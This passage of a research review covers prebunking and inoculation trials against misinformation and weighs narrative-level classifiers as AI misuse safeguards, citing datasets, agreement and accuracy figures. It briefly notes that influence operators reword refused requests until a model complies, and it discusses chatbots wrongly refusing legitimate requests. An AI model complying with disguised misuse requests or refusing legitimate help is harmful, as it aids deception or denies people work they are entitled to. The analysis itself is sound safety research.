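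Broad protection is also hard to achieve with prebunks that don't teach manipulation techniques. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) tested six short texts of this kind on 6,816 people, who read one text or none before seeing 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. One text described the scientific consensus, another explained why climate scientists deserve trust, and another asked readers to think about accuracy. Five of the six made people more motivated to resist persuasion, but the researchers found almost no evidence that any protected people's beliefs, feelings or behaviour.

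The climate and European trials differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Spampatti and colleagues describe the protective effects in the climate trial as all below 0.20, and the European videos' effects on ratings were also below 0.20. The trials also measured different outcomes. Viewers in the European trial judged whether a post was manipulative, while the climate trial measured whether 20 hostile messages in a row changed what people thought and did. A person could recognise every trick in those messages and still become less supportive of climate policy.

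### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The psychologists Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that earlier inoculation studies had a basic flaw. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that these studies reported that people correctly categorised more false stories after the training. But people could have become more likely to call any story false, which signal detection theory calls a change in bias (c), without getting better at telling true stories from false ones, which it calls a gain in discernment (d′).

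The first *Bad News* experiment shows why the objection matters. The effect was 0.37 when measured only on misleading posts, but the improvement in discernment was 0.10. Roozenbeek and colleagues reply that the loss of trust in real news was small, that players still rated real news as reliable, and that it can be healthy to check more than one source before believing a headline. That is a reasonable defence of a game for the public, but it would be a weaker defence of a filter, because a wrongly flagged user can't fix the error by reading a second source.

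Meta-analyses give prebunking more support. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Prebunking made misinformation less credible to participants (d = −0.36) and real information more credible (d = 0.20), whereas general suspicion would have lowered both. Participants also got better at telling the two apart (d = 0.20).

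These averages come from very different studies, though, and only 12 of the 42 reported credibility discernment. Lu's team found only two studies on health misinformation that reported it, and their combined effect of 0.06 was not statistically significant. The team also pooled lessons about techniques with lessons about specific content, which did better on some outcomes. The overall figure of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence of how well technique lessons transfer.

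Simchon and colleagues later conducted a meta-analysis using signal detection theory, the method the critics had called for. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis shows inoculation helps people discern manipulation without making them unduly sceptical of credible content. Van der Linden co-wrote both papers and has helped develop many of the interventions, so independent tests are especially useful.

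*Does protection come at a cost?* (Spiridonova, Stavrova and van Beest, 2025) reports one such test from Tilburg University. To avoid picking headlines that suited their intervention, the researchers drew real ones at random from a dataset of true and fake news. After the training, people rated fake news as less accurate but rated true news the same as before, and they did not become more cynical. This is probably the best single reply to the objection, because neither the headlines nor the sampling favoured the intervention.

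The Tilburg results also suggest a limit on transfer. Fake headlines used more misinformation strategies than true ones, so learning to spot those strategies can help people identify fakes. But the training worked better on headlines that used more strategies. A plainly worded lie, such as a calm, ten-word rumour that staff burned ballots on Tuesday, offers few clues to people trained this way.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) also found this gap between spotting manipulation and spotting falsehood. Pennycook and colleagues, including Goldberg and Lewandowsky, who had also worked on the 2022 videos, tested a video about emotional language. Khimani describes five experiments using headlines about current events in *Lessons learned*, a series on health communication from Harvard's public health school. The video helped people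 identify emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They improved at that only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

For influence operations, this is less of a defect than it appears, because a person who notices manipulation might catch stories that are true but misleading, such as the one about the vaccinated doctor. But honest people often use emotional language too, and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a post can be emotionally charged without containing a fallacy. Someone who lost a relative to a disease may write about it with every feature the video warns against.

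Whether prebunking makes people more suspicious also depends on the question they answer. In the European trial, viewers did not rate harmless posts as more manipulative, but they found more techniques in those posts when they had to pick one from a list. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wrong answers on the list may have confused people, and they note that their sets of harmless posts were not very reliable measures. Both are plausible, but confusion alone doesn't explain why viewers of all three videos made more of these mistakes than the control group, who saw the same kind of list.

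Together, the trials suggest that prebunking improves discernment on average, but by much less than the fall in belief in misinformation implies. The critics were right about how to measure prebunking's effect, but the stronger claim that it only makes people more suspicious doesn't fit the later results.

### Decay and boosters

Most of this evidence comes from tests that people took minutes after the lesson. Researchers measured the effect immediately in 35 of the 42 studies that Lu and colleagues combined, and the median delay in the YouTube study was 18.4 hours. Tests this early can't show whether a lesson wears off within a week or lasts for years.

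The effects of prebunking can last longer if people get reminders. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe earlier research in which the *Bad News* game still had a detectable effect after 13 weeks among players who received regular "booster shots". Van der Linden and colleagues report that inoculation effects often fade without such reminders, and that how well people remember the lesson is a leading predictor of how quickly they fade.

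Their own Instagram study seems to show a much more durable effect. They showed 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, which included a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, they asked some users which technique another headline used. About 60% of those who had watched the video answered correctly, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap had barely changed.

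The 21-percentage-point gap is far larger than the YouTube result, probably in part because of the study's design. The researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, and these people may have been more attentive to begin with. Instagram does not allow true random assignment, so the team formed the control group from users born in April, July or October. Only about 1% of the people who saw the poll answered it, and those who answered five months later were probably different people from those who answered earlier.

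The poll had one question and two answers, fearmongering and false dilemma. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the control group's 38% means that most untrained users chose the wrong answer. Someone who remembered only that the video was about frightening headlines could have chosen the right one. The poll included no harmless headline, so it could not show whether viewers had begun to see fearmongering where there was none. The study is decent evidence that some people remember a simple lesson for months, but it did not test any technique that the video left out.

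The European trial weakly suggests that remembering a video isn't enough. Participants who said they had already seen one of the videos online were the most confident in their ability to spot manipulation, but generally did worse at it than those who had not. Biddlestone and colleagues take this as a reason to offer boosters. Another possible explanation is that people who readily say they have seen a video answer other questions less carefully. Only a few hundred people said they had seen one, and they had not been randomly assigned to see it earlier.

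Broader protection may also be less durable. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that lessons covering several techniques protect more broadly than short lessons on a single technique, but are harder to remember and don't last as long. A campaign could avoid this trade-off by teaching one technique well if the training transferred strongly to untaught techniques. In the European trial, however, the gains on untaught techniques were at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, even though people took the test straight after the video.

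## Prebunking a narrative compared with prebunking a claim

A prebunk can also target a narrative, which is broader than a single claim but narrower than a technique. In *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (2022), Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues give the example of a claim that 31,000 scientists signed a petition disputing human-caused climate change. A fact-checker would investigate the petition, while a narrative prebunk would warn people about attempts to make climate scientists look divided and might never mention the petition. The guide, which Google's Jigsaw unit helped to write, says that narrative prebunks work much better against new claims that share the same false foundation, but it cites no trial for that comparison.

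Suppose the county makes a short video to counter the story that its elections are rigged, using the burned-ballots rumour as its example. Viewers who then reject that rumour may just remember the video. If they also reject the tale about voting machines in the river, the video has protected them against a new claim in the same story. If they get better at spotting a false rumour about a hospital, the protection extends to a different story. Most trials measure only some of these outcomes.

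### Three videos about vaccine injury

*Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance* (Piltch-Loeb, Su and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial that comes closest to comparing narratives with claims. The researchers first analysed six months of content from ten anti-vaccine or COVID-denialist channels and listed 22 narrative tropes and 16 rhetorical strategies. The tropes ranged from the general idea that the vaccine injures people to the theory that intelligence agencies were promoting it as a bioweapon. The strategies included borrowing the language of reproductive rights and using nauseating colours or low-frequency sounds to make viewers uneasy.

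The researchers made three 30-second videos about one broad story, vaccine injury. The fact-based video said that only two in every million vaccinated people claimed to have been injured. The "narrative" video warned that people trying to change viewers' minds might show needles and crying babies or play unsettling sounds. The third video combined the two. The researchers showed each of 1,991 unvaccinated American adults either one of these videos or one about making a paper aeroplane. Everyone then watched the same piece of vaccine misinformation and answered questions about it. The table gives the statistically adjusted average scores.

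| Video | Recognising rhetorical strategies | Willingness to share the misinformation | Willingness to get vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper aeroplane | 3.67 | 4.11 | 2.77 |
| Narrative | 3.98 | 3.90 | 3.05 |
| Fact-based | 4.10 | 3.90 | 3.05 |
| Hybrid | 4.14 | 3.89 | 3.05 |

All three prebunking videos did better than the paper aeroplane control on every measure, and the researchers found no significant difference among the three. This doesn't show that narrative and claim-level messages work equally well, because the "narrative" video mostly taught rhetoric, so the trial compared facts with techniques. The sample was also too small to rule out modest differences. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a gap of 0.33 points between a video and the control, but the largest gap between any two prebunking videos was 0.16.

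The groups weren't randomised either. The team recruited each one through a separate survey, and the average age was 36.6 in the narrative group and 43.6 in the hybrid group. The researchers adjusted for age, education, attitudes to vaccines and several other differences, but could not adjust for differences they hadn't measured. The three prebunking groups also contain the same numbers of Black, Hispanic and Asian participants (59, 21 and 20), which would be unlikely to happen by chance in separate samples. Recruitment quotas or an error in the table could explain this.

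The recognition scores are also odd, because the questions were about scary music, weird colours and vague language, yet the video about injury statistics raised the scores at least as much as the one that warned about unsettling sounds. Perhaps any warning about vaccine misinformation makes people more suspicious of the next video they see. Nobody watched a harmless second video, so the trial can't separate suspicion from better judgement. It also used only one test video, again about COVID-19 vaccines, so it can't show whether a message about vaccine injury helps with new claims about injury, or with a separate story such as the bioweapon theory.

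### Facts against techniques

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017) reports a randomised experiment about climate change that compares facts and techniques more clearly. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker asked Americans to read a mock news article that gave contrarian scientists the same standing as mainstream ones. Some participants first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Others first read about how the tobacco industry staged debates to make scientists look divided over smoking. A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.

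The article lowered people's estimate of how many climate scientists agree, from 68.9% in a control group that didn't read it to 63.5%. Among those who had first read about tobacco, the estimate was 70.0%, so a lesson about one industry protected people against the same technique on another topic. The estimate was much higher, at 86.1%, among those who had first read the fact about consensus, since that message gave them the answer. The two messages had more similar effects on acceptance of human-caused warming, with average scores of 3.52 for the fact and 3.46 for the technique, compared with 3.25 for people who had read only the article. Reading both messages raised the score only to 3.53.

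The fact about consensus is also broader than a typical fact-check. It contradicts the petition claim and any other claim that climate scientists are evenly split, so it works against the narrative as well as the individual claim. A trial that compares facts with techniques therefore can't settle how prebunking a claim compares with prebunking a narrative.

In public debates with people who deny established science, correcting the denier's facts and exposing the denier's technique also work about equally well at reducing the harm to the audience's attitudes, and doing both adds little. But these rebuttals answer an argument the audience has just heard, so the results don't show whether the effect carries over to new claims or stories.

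The similarity may arise partly because both kinds of message alarm people. Amazeen, Krishna and Su (2026), in *Apprehensive or Motivational Threat?*, compared technique-based warnings with mainly fact-based ones among 1,150 American adults, using disinformation about COVID-19 and genetically modified organisms. With both types of warning, apprehension was crucial to people's resistance, while motivation to defend their beliefs had no influence. People who processed the messages defensively benefited less. The result suggests that a message can work partly by making people wary, which doesn't necessarily make them better at telling true information from false. It doesn't show whether a warning about one topic helped with the other.

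### New claims in the same story

Research on pro-Russian comments tests more directly whether prebunking protects people against new claims. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (2021), Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle studied astroturfing, which means faking public support for an opinion, for example with comments from invented people. They showed such comments to 2,353 participants and tested three ways of preparing people for them. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, the main distinction is between "refutational-same" messages, which rebut the arguments in the later comments, and "refutational-different" messages, which rebut other arguments.

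*Pro-Kremlin disinformation is often able to influence people's opinions, research shows*, from Euromaidan Press, reports that only the first kind of message worked, the kind that debunked the exact argument people went on to read. In the county, a video about burned ballots would leave viewers unprotected against the river story. Zerback and Töpfl got a similar result when they measured what readers thought the public believed. The abstract in the University of Passau's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions* reports that only the same-argument message helped, and only for a short time.

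*Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites an older, more encouraging meta-analysis, which found that messages rebutting different arguments from those people later encountered protected them just as well as messages rebutting the same arguments. The meta-analysis covered inoculation in general, while Zerback's experiments used propaganda that posed as the opinions of ordinary people. Such propaganda may persuade partly by making a view look popular, which rebutting a different argument doesn't address. Protection can therefore extend to new claims in the same narrative, but developers and campaigners shouldn't assume that it will.

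The most encouraging evidence for narrative-level prebunking comes from research on elections. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), Carey, Fogarty and colleagues told Americans how officials secure elections and warned them to expect false claims about the 2022 midterms. The message also changed beliefs about the 2020 presidential election, which it didn't target. Of the people who received it, 75.4% said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 71.8% of the control group. Among Republicans, the shares were 38.5% and 32.5%. But the message did not measurably reduce the number of House seats that people expected fraud to decide in 2022.

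A similar message in Brazil worked on every measure the researchers used. It raised confidence in the 2026 election and in the 2022 election, for which 63.4% of participants were on the confident side of the scale, compared with 56.6% of the control group. Participants also became better at recognising both true and false statements about election procedures, so they weren't simply rejecting more of what they read. These statements closely matched the content of the message, so they don't test whether the effect extends to new claims. The changes in participants' views about other elections and about how common fraud is are better evidence that the effect transfers within the narrative. The experiments did not test unrelated narratives, such as rumours about vaccines.

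In a third experiment, Carey and colleagues gave some Americans the facts about election security without the warning. The facts alone significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while the version with the warning improved none. The two versions differed significantly on only one measure, so the evidence that the warning did harm is modest. Both versions greatly reduced belief in specific false statements. Among Republicans, the share who believed them fell from 41.3% to 24.4% with the warning and to 19.7% without it.

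Fogarty suggests in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that warning people they might be misled can make them sceptical of the message itself, especially when politics is highly polarised. This seems to conflict with the finding that apprehension was crucial to resistance, though the two studies used different topics and outcomes. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) also supports the use of facts, and cites a growing body of research in which facts change people's minds on contentious political topics.

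Facts about procedures probably transfer because they apply to many claims. Suppose the county explains that staff number every ballot, record the total and destroy the blank leftovers in front of observers from both parties. A resident can use that explanation to assess the claims about the Tuesday and Thursday fires, and a rumour that hasn't started yet. It may not help with the claim about voting machines in the river, which would require a different fact. How much a narrative prebunk covers therefore depends on which facts it gives, not only on how broadly it describes the narrative.

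### Campaigns against particular narratives

Prebunking campaigns often address both narratives and manipulation techniques. In late 2022, Jigsaw ran videos in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to counter two stories about Ukrainian refugees, one blaming them for the rising cost of living and the other portraying them as violent. According to Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, the campaign reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in two weeks. Cybersecurity Help's *Google's prebunking study shows a rise in users capable of spotting disinformation* describes two videos in each country, one for each story. The first story relied on scapegoating and the second on fearmongering, so each video also taught viewers about a technique.

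Jigsaw's survey found that viewers became better at recognising disinformation tactics. This doesn't show whether they resisted new claims about refugees or changed their minds about refugees. A viewer could correctly label a headline as fearmongering and still believe that refugees are dangerous. The campaign deliberately emphasised techniques, which Roozenbeek, who worked on it, told Reuters (2022) are predictable.

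Later campaigns by Google and Moonshot also measured technique recognition, and their results varied widely by country. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* reports average improvements of 8.7% in Ukraine, 5.4% in Germany, 1.8% in Indonesia and 1.5% for a campaign across five EU countries. With this much variation, comparing a narrative campaign in one country with a technique campaign in another would be weak evidence of which approach works better.

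*Identity is key, but Inoculation helps* (Ziemer, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) reports a German experiment that tested inoculation against typical pro-Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine, with 303 participants who had a Russian migration background and 294 who did not. Inoculation helped participants recognise disinformation and made it less credible to them. It also made them hold Russia more responsible for the war and feel more solidarity with Ukraine. Russian identity was associated with greater susceptibility to disinformation, but it did not significantly weaken the effect of inoculation.

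The evidence that prebunking can weaken a whole narrative is stronger here than in the refugee campaign, because people's views of the war changed as well as their ability to spot disinformation. But all these outcomes concerned the war, so they don't show protection against other narratives. We also can't tell from an overall improvement how much people improved on claims they hadn't seen before.

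Narrative prebunking also works less well on committed believers. Harjani and colleagues describe videos against white supremacist narratives that worked on most viewers but had no effect on those who already held strong white supremacist beliefs. In the election experiments, by contrast, the effects were often largest among people who were initially more misinformed. This may be because many people who doubt an election know little about how officials run it, so a factual message can tell them something new.

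### What carries over to AI safeguards

A developer might reason that misleading stories recur, that people who learn a recurring pattern can resist new examples of it, and that a safeguard built around narratives should therefore catch claims nobody has listed. The first premise is the strongest because it concerns only the propaganda, not its readers. Harjani and colleagues compare a rumour from the 1800s that the smallpox vaccine would turn people into human-cow hybrids with the modern one that COVID-19 vaccines alter people's DNA. Piltch-Loeb and colleagues also reduced six months of material to 22 tropes. But they studied only anti-vaccine and COVID-denialist channels, so we can't tell from their list how often a worried parent's question would fit one of the tropes.

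The 12-nation trial of prebunking videos also found false alarms, with viewers seeing more techniques in harmless posts as well as in manipulative ones. Part of the problem is that honest writers use these techniques too. For *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026), Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen used a classifier to find persuasion techniques in news articles about climate change, then chose seven that appeared in both mainstream and misinforming outlets. The seven included name-calling, loaded language and appeals to authority.

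The team then added these techniques to true and false statements and showed them to 5,121 people in five European countries. The techniques reduced agreement overall, mainly with the true statements. A safeguard that treated loaded language or an appeal to authority as evidence of an influence operation would therefore flag many accurate articles. A safeguard that targeted narratives would run the same risk when sincere people repeat them, as they did in the argument over data centres.

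The size of the effects is much less informative. An improvement of 0.3 points on a rating scale can't be converted into the share of posts that a classifier would catch. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recognising a technique when a researcher asks about it from noticing it unprompted while scrolling. Inoculation clearly helps people when they are asked, but helps much less while they scroll. People can also get bored or forget the lesson after two weeks, whereas a classifier checks every text it receives and keeps its training. The weak results in people therefore don't show that a narrative classifier would be weak.

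Strong prebunking results in people wouldn't show that the same approach would work for a classifier. A resident who learns how the county handles ballots can combine this with what they already know about the county. A classifier may learn little more than the wording of its training examples. Only tests on claims and narratives missing from those examples can show how well it generalises.

The trials also taught people something different from what a narrative classifier learns. Most taught techniques. The election prebunks, which have some of the best evidence of transfer within a story, taught facts. A classifier trained on the superclaim "elections here are rigged" learns which texts support that message, but not whether it is true. The election experiments are closer to a chatbot answering a question about burned ballots by explaining the county's procedures, so they support giving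 people accurate information more than blocking a narrative.

Misuse safeguards also differ from prebunking because influence operators try to get past them. People who watch a prebunking video have no reason to evade its lesson, but an operator who gets a refusal can reword the request until the model complies. A classifier that recognises new claims from ordinary users could still miss claims that an operator has disguised.

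A false-positive rate that is tolerable for a warning could also be far too high for a refusal. A prebunking video leaves the speech it warns about in place, and viewers can decide that the warning doesn't apply. Suppose a resident sees staff leave a box of ballots unattended and wants to complain to the local newspaper. A neighbour who has watched the county's video may doubt the letter at first, but can still read it and ask the election office what happened. If a chatbot refuses to help because the letter fits the story that elections are rigged, the resident has to write it alone or give up.

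## Listing narratives and training classifiers to recognise them

Before a classifier can recognise the narrative "elections here are rigged", somebody has to write it down and describe which texts support it. Researchers have done this mainly for climate change and the war in Ukraine. Their datasets contain published material, such as news articles, blog posts and Telegram messages, but no requests to chatbots, so the results give an AI developer only an indirect estimate of how well a narrative-level safeguard would work.

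### Writing the list

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) introduced CARDS, a list of arguments against climate science and climate policy that several later datasets built on. The researchers started with claims that earlier research had identified, then refined the list as they read thousands of randomly chosen paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs. The final list has five broad categories: global warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, its effects aren't bad, climate solutions won't work, and climate science and scientists are unreliable. These categories contain 27 narrower entries, which in turn contain another 49. The researchers call all of them claims, but many are broad enough to be superclaims.

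Coan and colleagues note that many entries on the list contain a reasoning fallacy, but some are true statements that mislead only when people draw the wrong conclusion from them. For example, it may be cold somewhere today, but that doesn't mean global warming has stopped. A few entries are respectable positions that contrarians share with mainstream experts, such as the view that carbon capture technology is unproven.

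These respectable positions later caused problems. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) explain that the original list blurred the difference between contrarian claims and claims that contrarians tend to make. It also covered policy arguments poorly, which mattered because the team wanted to study speeches in the US Congress. They therefore separated attacks on climate solutions from support for fossil fuels, and attacks on the science from attacks on scientists. But they warn that a model trained on the revised list "cannot, on its own, detect misinformation".

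In *PolyNarrative*, Nikolaidis, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2025) set out to list narratives across two topics and several languages. They started with CARDS and an existing list of pro-Russian narratives, and asked media analysts to add, split, reword and merge entries. The final list has 21 broad narratives and 74 narrower ones. For example, the broad narrative "Discrediting Ukraine" includes the narrower "Ukraine is a puppet of the West".

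The team tried to phrase each narrative as a concrete claim, but used general descriptions, such as "Criticism of institutions and authorities", where the arguments were too varied. That label isn't a superclaim, and it covers almost any complaint about a government's climate policy, including fair ones.

A developer listing narratives about the county's elections would face similar choices. "Election staff destroy ballots" and "voting machines change votes" would clearly belong under "elections here are rigged". "This county runs its elections badly" would be harder to place, because it might be promoted by people running an influence operation or by a voter who had queued for three hours.

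### Getting people to agree on the labels

People then read texts and mark which narratives each one supports. For PolyNarrative, two people labelled each paragraph of every article, and a third resolved their disagreements. If a paragraph fitted a broad narrative but none of the narrower ones beneath it, they marked it "Other".

Researchers usually measure how far labellers agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

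α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the labellers had assigned the same labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people read the same 100 posts about the county. Each marks five as supporting "elections here are rigged", but only three of these are the same posts. They agree on 96 of the 100 posts, mostly because neither marked 93 of them. They disagree on four posts, compared with about 9.5 expected by chance, so alpha is only about 0.58.

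Researchers often treat an agreement score of 0.667 as the minimum for reliable labels. PolyNarrative's labellers reached 0.571 for broad narratives and 0.480 for narrow ones, but only 0.283 for narrow labels on English articles about climate change. They often confused "Ukraine is a puppet of the West" with "The West does not care about Ukraine, only about its interests", and the team eventually told them to choose the first when Ukraine was the subject and the second when the West was. When two labellers chose different narrow labels, the labels belonged to the same broad narrative 67% of the time, so many of these disputes were about which version of a message an article supported.

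Agreement was somewhat better in ClimateCheck 2026, a contest in which software had to assign CARDS labels to social media claims. Four people labelled 958 claims, and at least three of them agreed on 83%. Abu Ahmad and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.785, but note that the label "no disinformation narrative", which applied to 71.5% of the data, dominates this figure. Their average alpha across labels, weighted by how common each label was, is 0.651, or 0.697 for the five broad categories.

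Agreement on individual narratives varied widely around these averages. Alpha was 0.795 for "Sea level rise is exaggerated", but 0.255 for the label that climate policies are ineffective or flawed and 0.122 for the label that they are harmful. It was slightly below zero for the narrative that human activities other than greenhouse gas emissions, such as land use, cause climate change. Labellers applied this last label to 12 claims, but no two labellers applied it to the same claim. The claims were accurate statements about topics such as deforestation, and in each case one labeller had mistaken the topic for the narrative.

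Other cases depended on tone. One post said that scientists were still working on the final numbers for sea level rise. This could be neutral reporting or a hint that the science is unsettled, and the two researchers who settled disputes decided that the word "final" was meant to cast doubt. They were more lenient with an accurate post about the weather on Jupiter that had the hashtag "#Climate". Some labellers thought it hinted that natural cycles explain warming on Earth, but the researchers marked it as containing no narrative. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat such judgement calls as correct answers.

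### How accurate the classifiers are

A developer can train a model on labelled texts or give a general-purpose model the list and ask which narratives a text supports. Researchers usually score the results with F1, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of real cases that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an article supports two narratives and the classifier assigns three labels, one of them correct, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.40. Sample F1 averages this score over texts. Macro F1 gives each narrative equal weight, however rare it is.

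On PolyNarrative, the best systems reached a sample F1 of 0.58 for broad climate narratives and 0.52 for broad narratives about the war. For narrow narratives, the best scores were 0.35 for climate and 0.38 for the war. Macro F1 for narrow labels was only about 0.2, partly because some narratives had very few examples. Labellers marked "Amplifying Climate Fears" in 1,024 paragraphs and "Green policies are geopolitical instruments" in 14. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that a Llama model generally did worse when they prompted it with the full labelling guidelines than with only the label names.

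Competition improved these scores somewhat. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used the same list and added articles in Hindi. According to the annotation guidelines, 35 people labelled the material. The best sample F1 for narrow narratives ranged from 0.438 in English to 0.535 in Hindi. The English winner did only slightly better than the hypothetical classifier that got one label right out of three.

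Results from the 2026 version of CARDS are much more encouraging. Coan and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model that reached an F1 of 0.852 at the most detailed level of the list. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 0.881 without any extra training, but cost about ten times as much to run. Several differences probably explain why these scores are higher than the SemEval ones. The CARDS team worked in one language on one topic and had just rewritten the labels that confused their earlier classifier. The SemEval systems had to find every narrative in a full news article, where a narrative may appear in only one paragraph.

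Results on ClimateCheck depend heavily on the choice of score. The winning system had a macro F1 of 0.625 but a micro F1 of 0.844, which pools all the decisions and so favours common labels. On average, the systems gave 81% of the test claims exactly the right labels. They did well on the many claims with no narrative and worse on those with one. Their most common wrong answer was "no disinformation narrative", so they missed narratives more often than they falsely flagged them.

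All these models are well behind the best ones available now, and newer ones would probably do better. But larger models don't always do better. The ClimateCheck winner used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, instructed to break down the claim, choose a broad category and then choose a narrower label. It beat a system based on the much more capable GPT-5.1, which had a macro F1 of 0.583. This step-by-step reasoning used roughly 25 times as much energy as asking for an immediate answer, which matters for a classifier that has to run on every conversation.

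The table compares the datasets. Its F1 scores are of different types, so they show roughly how well classifiers do on each dataset but not which dataset is easiest.

| Dataset | Labelled texts | Broad / narrow labels | Agreement (α), broad / narrow | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyNarrative (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | 1,465 news articles | 21 / 74 | 0.57 / 0.48 | Broad 0.52–0.58, narrow 0.35–0.38 (sample) |
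| SemEval-2025 Task 10 (Piskorski and colleagues) | 2,427 news articles | 21 / 74 | – / 0.46 | Narrow 0.44–0.54 (sample) |
| ClimateCheck 2026 (Abu Ahmad and colleagues) | 958 social media claims | 5 / 27 | 0.70 / 0.65 | Narrow 0.63 (macro) |
| Pro-Russian narratives on Telegram (Vistak and colleagues) | 412 messages | 9 / 32 | 0.72 / 0.63 | Broad 0.76 (weighted by frequency) |

The PolyNarrative team used software to rank articles by how persuasive they were and how likely they were to contain a listed narrative, then chose mainly the highest-ranked ones. Far fewer texts in ordinary traffic support a listed narrative, so a classifier's precision would probably be lower there.

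### Where fact-checking fails

ClimateCheck also tested how well systems could verify the same claims against scientific papers. The systems found relevant papers about equally well for all five broad categories. They most easily refuted claims that the effects of climate change aren't bad, but had trouble with claims attacking climate solutions or climate science.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues argue that better search won't fix this. Many attacks on climate solutions concern costs or values, which a scientific abstract can't settle. An abstract is also weak evidence against the claim that scientists are dishonest, because anyone who believes the claim will distrust the abstract. The comparison covers only the two systems that attempted both tasks, but the explanation is convincing.

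Narrative-level safeguards could help where fact-checkers can't reach a verdict, because they don't need to establish whether a claim is true. But some of the narratives that are hard to fact-check are also the ones people disagree about most. Alpha, which measures agreement between labellers, was below 0.4 for every narrow label under "climate solutions won't work". A developer who switches from claims to narratives in this area would therefore rely on labellers who can't agree on what a text means.

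Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. A system could first identify the narrative and then decide how to check the claim. For example, it might compare a claim about sea level with scientific papers but send a claim about corrupt scientists to a person. None of the teams in the contest tried this.

### Finding narratives automatically

A list that people write by hand goes out of date and reflects what its authors already know. Software can help by proposing new entries. A language model extracts the claims from each document, other software groups them, a language model writes a superclaim for each group, and people judge the results. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev and colleagues compared two ways of grouping the claims.

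Clustering software turns each claim into an embedding and looks for groups of claims that lie close together. It discards any claim that doesn't belong to a large enough group. If the minimum size is 25, it discards a group of 20 similar claims about a hospital rumour.

The graph method links claims to one another and to the people, places and organisations they mention. The software then looks for communities, which are groups whose members have more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. A community can contain a single claim.

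The choice had a large effect on PolyNarrative, whose two main topics are Ukraine and climate change. With a minimum cluster size of 25, the default in earlier work, 83% of the labels from one version of the clustering method were about Ukraine and only 2.1% were about climate change. Smaller minimum sizes raised the climate share to between 27% and 34%, but a minimum of two produced 4,069 labels, more than people could reasonably check. With the comparable graph method at its default setting, 38% of the labels were about Ukraine and 29% were about climate change. Each topic made up at least 19.7% of that method's labels at every setting the researchers tried.

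The automatic scores hadn't revealed the missing topic, so the team noticed it only when people read the output. A developer who clustered user requests in the same way could compile a detailed list of narratives about a national election and miss a smaller campaign about a local hospital.

The graph method also produced many of its labels from single claims, between 30% and 62% across its main versions. Judges who didn't know how often a message had appeared still recognised many of these labels as disinformation narratives, although researchers usually assume that narratives can be identified by repetition. Upravitelev and colleagues think the judges had seen similar messages elsewhere. They acknowledge that a label might also have seemed plausible on its own, and that the judges might have been more sceptical if they had known it came from one claim.

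If the researchers are right, a developer can add a message to the list before it spreads. Somebody who knows the history of election rumours can recognise which narrative the first post about voting machines in the river belongs to. The drawback is that this relies on one person's sense of what is familiar instead of a count that anybody can repeat.

The study had only two judges, both co-authors with backgrounds in language technology. They accepted between 47% and 62% of the proposed labels as disinformation narratives, and agreed fairly well about which ones. They agreed much less about which narratives fell outside the topics of the existing lists. In one set of labels, at least one judge placed 53 outside those topics, but both judges did so for only 14. The researchers also tried language models as judges, but the models' judgments matched each other more closely than they matched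 those of the human judges.

The strongest candidate for a new entry came from a dataset of social media advertisements about climate policy. Both judges accepted the label "Market-driven energy production is superior to government regulation and restrictive environmental mandates", which the software had derived from 99 advertisements. The researchers proposed a new category for arguments against state regulation and for free markets. This category fills a gap in their list, and companies may well use the argument to obstruct climate policy. But ordinary political parties make the same argument, and the software had found no evidence of deception.

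### How far the classifiers generalise

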